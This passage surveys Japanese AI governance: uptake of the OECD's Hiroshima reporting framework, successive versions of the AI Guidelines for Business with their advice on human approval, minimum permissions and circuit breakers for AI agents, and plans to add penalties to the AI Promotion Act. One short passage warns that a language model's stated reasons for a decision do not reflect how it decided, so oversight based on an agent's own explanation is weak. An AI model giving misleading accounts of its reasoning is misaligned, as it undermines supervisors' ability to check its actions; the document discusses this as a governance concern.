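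The new version also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole setup, including the tools and data an agent can reach. One very small firm examines each tool for "what it could do without human action", which comes closer to addressing who decides than anything in the code.

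The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page listed 35 reports from 2026 by the end of November. Eight were Japanese and ten were French, though no French organisation had reported in 2025. Nineteen of the 35 organisations were new, bringing the total since the framework's launch to 44 organisations. Nine of the first 25, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not reported again, and all nine had passed the 12-month limit. Before version 2.0 launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, the OECD (2026) announced in May. Fewer than half of those it named had a report online six months later. Others may still report, since the OECD will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

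### Criticism and defence

Under the OECD's own rules, nobody verifies the answers. The threat of removal from the list is also weak, because staff do not assess the substance and will learn of a false answer only if someone else exposes it. Only 44 organisations in 11 countries have reported, while the Friends Group has 65 members. None is from Britain or Italy, although both belong to the G7 and Italy held the presidency that commissioned the framework. The count understates the coverage of advanced systems, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all reported twice, but Meta and the Chinese developers are missing.

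Defenders of the framework point out that companies under very different laws publicly answer the same questions, including Japanese firms with no binding duty to disclose their safety practices and German firms subject to the AI Act. There is some evidence that the framework and the EU's rules fit together. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions touched on EU requirements, and that 58 per cent of those aligned strongly or partly. A little under half of all the questions therefore aligned to some degree, which is enough to save a company some work but not to make a report a substitute for compliance.

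The claim that the reports are comparable is harder to support. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the first 24 organisations described company-wide practice, 10 mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model. The tick-boxes should make comparison easier. Yet participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking of reports because they feared it would penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since Preferred Networks would score worse for admitting its gaps than a company that wrote vaguely. Without comparison, however, a careful company gains little over a careless one, and customers have less reason to read the reports.

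Companies see some benefit in taking part. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose motives included visibility in international policy and alignment with international norms. Others used their reports to reassure clients or prepare for regulation. This partly answers the question, put to METI in 2021, of what a firm gains from following a voluntary text. But the interviews covered only firms that had chosen to report. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, which drew 110 responses, about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

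To show that reporting makes AI safer, researchers would need evidence of changes in what companies do. So far they have only participants' own accounts of better coordination. Sixteen organisations have now reported in both years, so researchers can begin to look for such changes, but because the questionnaire is new, it will be difficult to tell whether an answer changed because the company's practice did or because the question did.

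## The AI Guidelines for Business and the AI law of 2025

While the G7 negotiated the Hiroshima documents in 2023, MIC and METI began to merge three overlapping sets of guidelines: MIC's 2017 draft for developers, its 2019 guidelines on using AI and METI's 2022 governance guidelines. According to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they published a draft in December 2023 and the finished AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024.

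The public took far more interest than before. The Social Principles had drawn 115 comments, and METI's guidelines had drawn 12. Between 20 January and 19 February 2024, MIC and METI received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. Publishers, broadcasters, the record industry's association and an anime federation took part, probably because generative AI now affected people who earn a living from writing, music and pictures.

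The ministries used the main part of the text to describe the kind of society Japan wants and the principles businesses should follow. The appendices show how to apply these principles, with explanations, a checklist and examples from companies. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1”* (2025) traces the description of society to the three values of 2019, the principles partly to MIC's two texts, and the chapter on management to METI's cycle of agile governance.

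Separate parts of the AI Guidelines for Business address AI developers, who build AI; AI providers, who offer it in a product or service; and AI business users, who use it in their work. Government bodies count as businesses here, and one company can have several roles. For example, a firm that adapts an existing model and sells the result is both a developer and a provider.

This shared vocabulary solves the problem that the older texts had created for a bank that buys a loan-screening program. The bank is now an AI business user, no matter who maintains the program. The loan applicant is a "non-business user". The guidelines do not address such people, but the ministries ask the bank to keep AI from causing them unexpected disadvantages.

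### From seven principles to ten

The ministries turned the seven principles of 2019 into ten common guiding principles, drawing on foreign texts such as the OECD's as well as their own.

| Social Principles, 2019 | AI Guidelines for Business, since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | 1. Human-centric |
| No separate principle | 2. Safety |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | 3. Fairness; 6. Transparency; 7. Accountability |
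| Privacy protection | 4. Privacy protection |
| Ensuring security | 5. Ensuring security |
| Education and literacy | 8. Education and literacy |
| Fair competition | 9. Ensuring fair competition |
| Innovation | 10. Innovation |

Safety was new relative to the Social Principles, but both of MIC's earlier texts had included it. Splitting up the sixth principle mattered more in practice, because a company can now see that keeping logs falls under transparency and naming a responsible person falls under accountability.

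Businesses are meant to carry out the first seven principles themselves and to pursue the last three together with society. The last three are described in much less detail. Fair competition has only one sentence, in which the ministries expect every business to help maintain a competitive environment. In 2019 the Council had aimed this principle at the countries and companies that hold most AI resources.

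The human-centric principle has grown to cover disinformation, systems that manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and the environmental impact of large models. The parts of the guidelines written for developers, providers and users add nothing to this principle, so all three groups work from the same general text.

The ministries also placed the twelve Hiroshima principles for all AI actors in Part 2 and the code of conduct in Part 3, where they encourage developers of advanced AI systems to join the reporting framework. The guidelines therefore contain two overlapping lists of principles, one of ten and one of twelve.

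### Version 1.2 and human judgement

The ministries treat the guidelines as a "living document". They issued version 1.01 in November 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化*, 2026). Version 1.1 added material on generative AI, contracts and the classification of risks.

MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) introduced definitions of AI agents and physical AI. It defines an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", and a footnote adds that some degree of autonomy is enough. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve an objective that people have given it, and acts "without human intervention".

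Read literally, that last phrase would exclude a robot that waits for a person's approval. The phrase may be an accident of the English version, which the ministries call provisional. Their Japanese draft of 12 March lacks it and defines physical AI by its direct effect on the physical world, such as moving or handling things.

The ministries went well beyond the Council on the human role in decisions. Under safety, they ask businesses to make sure that people can control AI as necessary, depending on how severe and how likely the harm is. Under fairness, they ask businesses to consider timely human intervention "rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". The fairness clause was already in version 1.1.

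The most specific passage in the AI Guidelines for Business is in the part for AI business users, and it covers companies that use AI output to help evaluate a particular person or group. For example, a bank that uses AI to help assess a loan applicant should tell the applicant so, follow the recommended procedures for accuracy and fairness, and have a person make a reasonable judgement. If the applicant asks for an explanation, the bank should give one.

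The person making that judgement should also allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The ministries suggest training staff in the limits of AI and having them work through the reasons for a decision themselves before approving it. Without such precautions, a loan officer could approve every result the program produced, and the bank would still appear to have human review.

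These provisions largely avoid Kitano's 2019 objection, because they firmly request human judgement for the evaluation of people. For something like collision avoidance, companies have only the general test of severity and likelihood, which leaves room for a machine to act alone.

AI agents make human oversight harder because they take many steps between human decisions. The changes that MIC and METI presented in March 2026 therefore add advice on agents to the appendices. The ministries advise providers to include a way for people to make judgements and to give an agent only the permissions it needs. They advise business users to rely on human judgement where the output could do serious harm, and to check regularly what the agent has done.

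Developers are warned that the reason a language model gives for a decision is plausible but doesn't describe how the model reached it. A supervisor who approves an agent's action based on the agent's own explanation may therefore have learned very little.

Some of the people and groups behind the 2019 text are still involved in this one. MIC lists Sudoh as chair of the conference that approves MIC's part of each update. Nakagawa, who took part in the Council's debate on human intervention, sits on the MIC study group that does most of the work on that part. The study group on technology for the elderly, which had a seat on the Council, is represented on both the conference and MIC's study group. MIC's study group also includes people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SoftBank, alongside academics, lawyers and a consumer federation.

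### What companies do with the guidelines

From 15 October to 7 November 2025, MIC ran an online survey of companies in five industry associations. It received 120 responses from 112 firms. Of these, 66 came from AI business users, 38 from providers and 10 from developers. Among respondents, 81 per cent said their organisation knew of the guidelines, and 46 per cent said it had used them in its work on AI governance.

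The most common uses were writing or updating internal rules, passing the guidelines on to colleagues and getting an overview of the risks. One company had added points from the guidelines to its information-security assessment, and another read them through at the start of each development project. In October 2026, an association of cloud-service companies told MIC that it had also drawn on the guidelines for a new certification, in which a third party confirms what a provider discloses about its generative AI, such as which model it uses.

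These percentages are weak evidence about the small shops, clinics and manufacturers that make up much of the economy. The five associations include the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, whose members have a professional interest in AI, and firms that had never heard of the guidelines were less likely to answer.

The apparent growth in use, from 40 per cent a year earlier, is also uncertain. The 2024 survey had 80 responses from three associations, which did not yet include the AI Governance Association. In October 2026 the ministries began a broader survey through 32 associations, which also covers local governments.

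Respondents could name up to five aspects of governance that mattered most to them:

| Aspect | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Security measures | 67 |
| Disinformation and false output | 59 |
| Privacy | 48 |
| Education and retraining | 35 |
| Human dignity and autonomy | 19 |
| Human judgement in decisions | 18 |
| Diversity and inclusion | 2 |
| Sustainability | 2 |
| Fair competition | 1 |

Diversity and sustainability are two of the three values on which the government founded the programme. The low counts do not prove that companies ignore them, because respondents with five choices are likely to start with the most immediate problems. A data leak is an immediate problem that harms the company itself, while unequal access to AI mostly harms other people. Only 18 of the 120 responses put human judgement among the top five, which suggests that the ministries' advice on it is not yet a priority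 for many firms.

### Complaints and the next version

Companies and experts complained most about length. The main part of version 1.2 has 41 pages in English, and the Japanese appendices have more than 90. One critic compared the text to a dictionary, whereas most readers want the steps for a particular task. Others objected to vague words such as "appropriate", and small firms did not know where to begin. The PDF was also difficult to search, because the search missed any keyword that ran over a line break.

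One contributor pointed out that nobody enforces the guidelines and suggested rewarding companies that comply. JEITA had asked METI for much the same in 2021.

In response, METI prepared a short guide for beginners and MIC prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passage, both due by the end of March 2026. The ministries also listed videos, a web version and an award for good practice as possibilities. The guide and the chatbot should help companies that want to follow the guidelines but find the text hard to navigate. Only the award would give other companies a reason to read the guidelines, and it is unlikely to outweigh the cost of compliance.

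On 30 October 2026 MIC's study group began work on the next version, which the ministries plan to publish in late March 2027. The secretariat admitted that the advice on agents in version 1.2 was basic and poorly organised. As 日本時事新聞 reports, it proposed to say what each kind of business should do, including in these three areas:

| Measure | AI developer | AI provider | AI business user |
|---|---|---|---|
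| Minimum permissions | Limit the data the model can consult | Limit the tools the agent can use | Check regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a "circuit breaker" that halts the system | Monitor the whole service | Decide in advance how staff will respond |
| Human approval | Design the model with approval in mind | Supply functions such as approval requests in a chat | Design the approval procedure |

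For physical AI, the secretariat listed emergency stop buttons, which had already come up in the Council's 2019 debate, and safety devices that work independently of the software.

The proposal would make it much clearer who has to arrange for human approval, but it would also give business users a lot of work. A large bank can check logs and train staff to take over from an agent, but a company of ten people may have bought the agent because it had no staff to spare. The secretariat had not yet settled the wording, and asked the study group whether any items would be too difficult.

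It also proposes shortening the seven-page preface and moving the company examples into a separate volume, with more from small businesses and users of AI. There are now eleven examples, mostly from technology firms.

### The AI Promotion Act

Until 2025 Japan had no general law on AI. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Under Article 16 the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and can respond with guidance, advice and "other necessary measures". The Act sets no penalties for companies.

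On December 19, 2025, the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, as Article 13 of the AI law requires. On December 23, the cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan, which aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan also commits the government to preparing and publicizing guidelines.

The Article 13 guideline is broader than the AI Guidelines for Business because it addresses everyone involved in AI, including research institutions, but it is less detailed. It refers companies that offer AI products to international norms, technical standards and existing guidelines, and the Cabinet Office publishes a list of the ministries' texts for this purpose. The AI Guidelines for Business thus supplement with practical detail a general guideline that now has a basis in law. Both remain voluntary,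 so a rejected loan applicant, for example, cannot use either to make the bank reconsider.

The government soon found its powers too weak. A working group at the Cabinet Office began to review the Act on 28 October 2026. In its outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail, the group noted that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16. It did not name them. The group also cited growing concern about cyberattacks, terrorism with biological, nuclear or other such weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI.

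Like METI's experts in 2021, the working group opposed a law for AI risks in general. It proposed an exception for providers whose systems are capable enough to play a central part in serious harm. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The same duties would apply to foreign companies with enough users in Japan. The group had not yet decided how capable a system must be for the duties to apply. Companies that only build someone else's AI into their own service would probably have lighter duties.

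The penalties would be indirect. The government would first ask a provider with poor safeguards for information or tell it what to change, and could penalize the provider only if it failed to comply. This would keep much of the cooperative character of soft law, but companies could no longer ignore the government without risking a penalty.

The six companies the group had heard from disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima framework to count towards any legal duty, which would give companies a stronger reason to write them. Google opposed obligations before release and wanted incident reports limited to serious actual damage in Japan. SB Intuitions warned that rules that did not apply to foreign providers would put Japanese ones at a disadvantage.

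On 27 November 2026 the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reports that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison for individuals. Parliament could still change these amounts. The fine would be small compared with the EU's, which can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

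The bill would end Japan's complete reliance on voluntary compliance, but only for a few powerful systems and a few kinds of harm. The voluntary guidelines would still cover whether a person reviews a loan, a job application or an exam result, except where another law applies.

Those other laws may change too. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to remove obstacles to the use of AI. Some of Japan's firmest protections for human decisions are in rules of this kind, such as the one that leaves the final medical judgement to a doctor.
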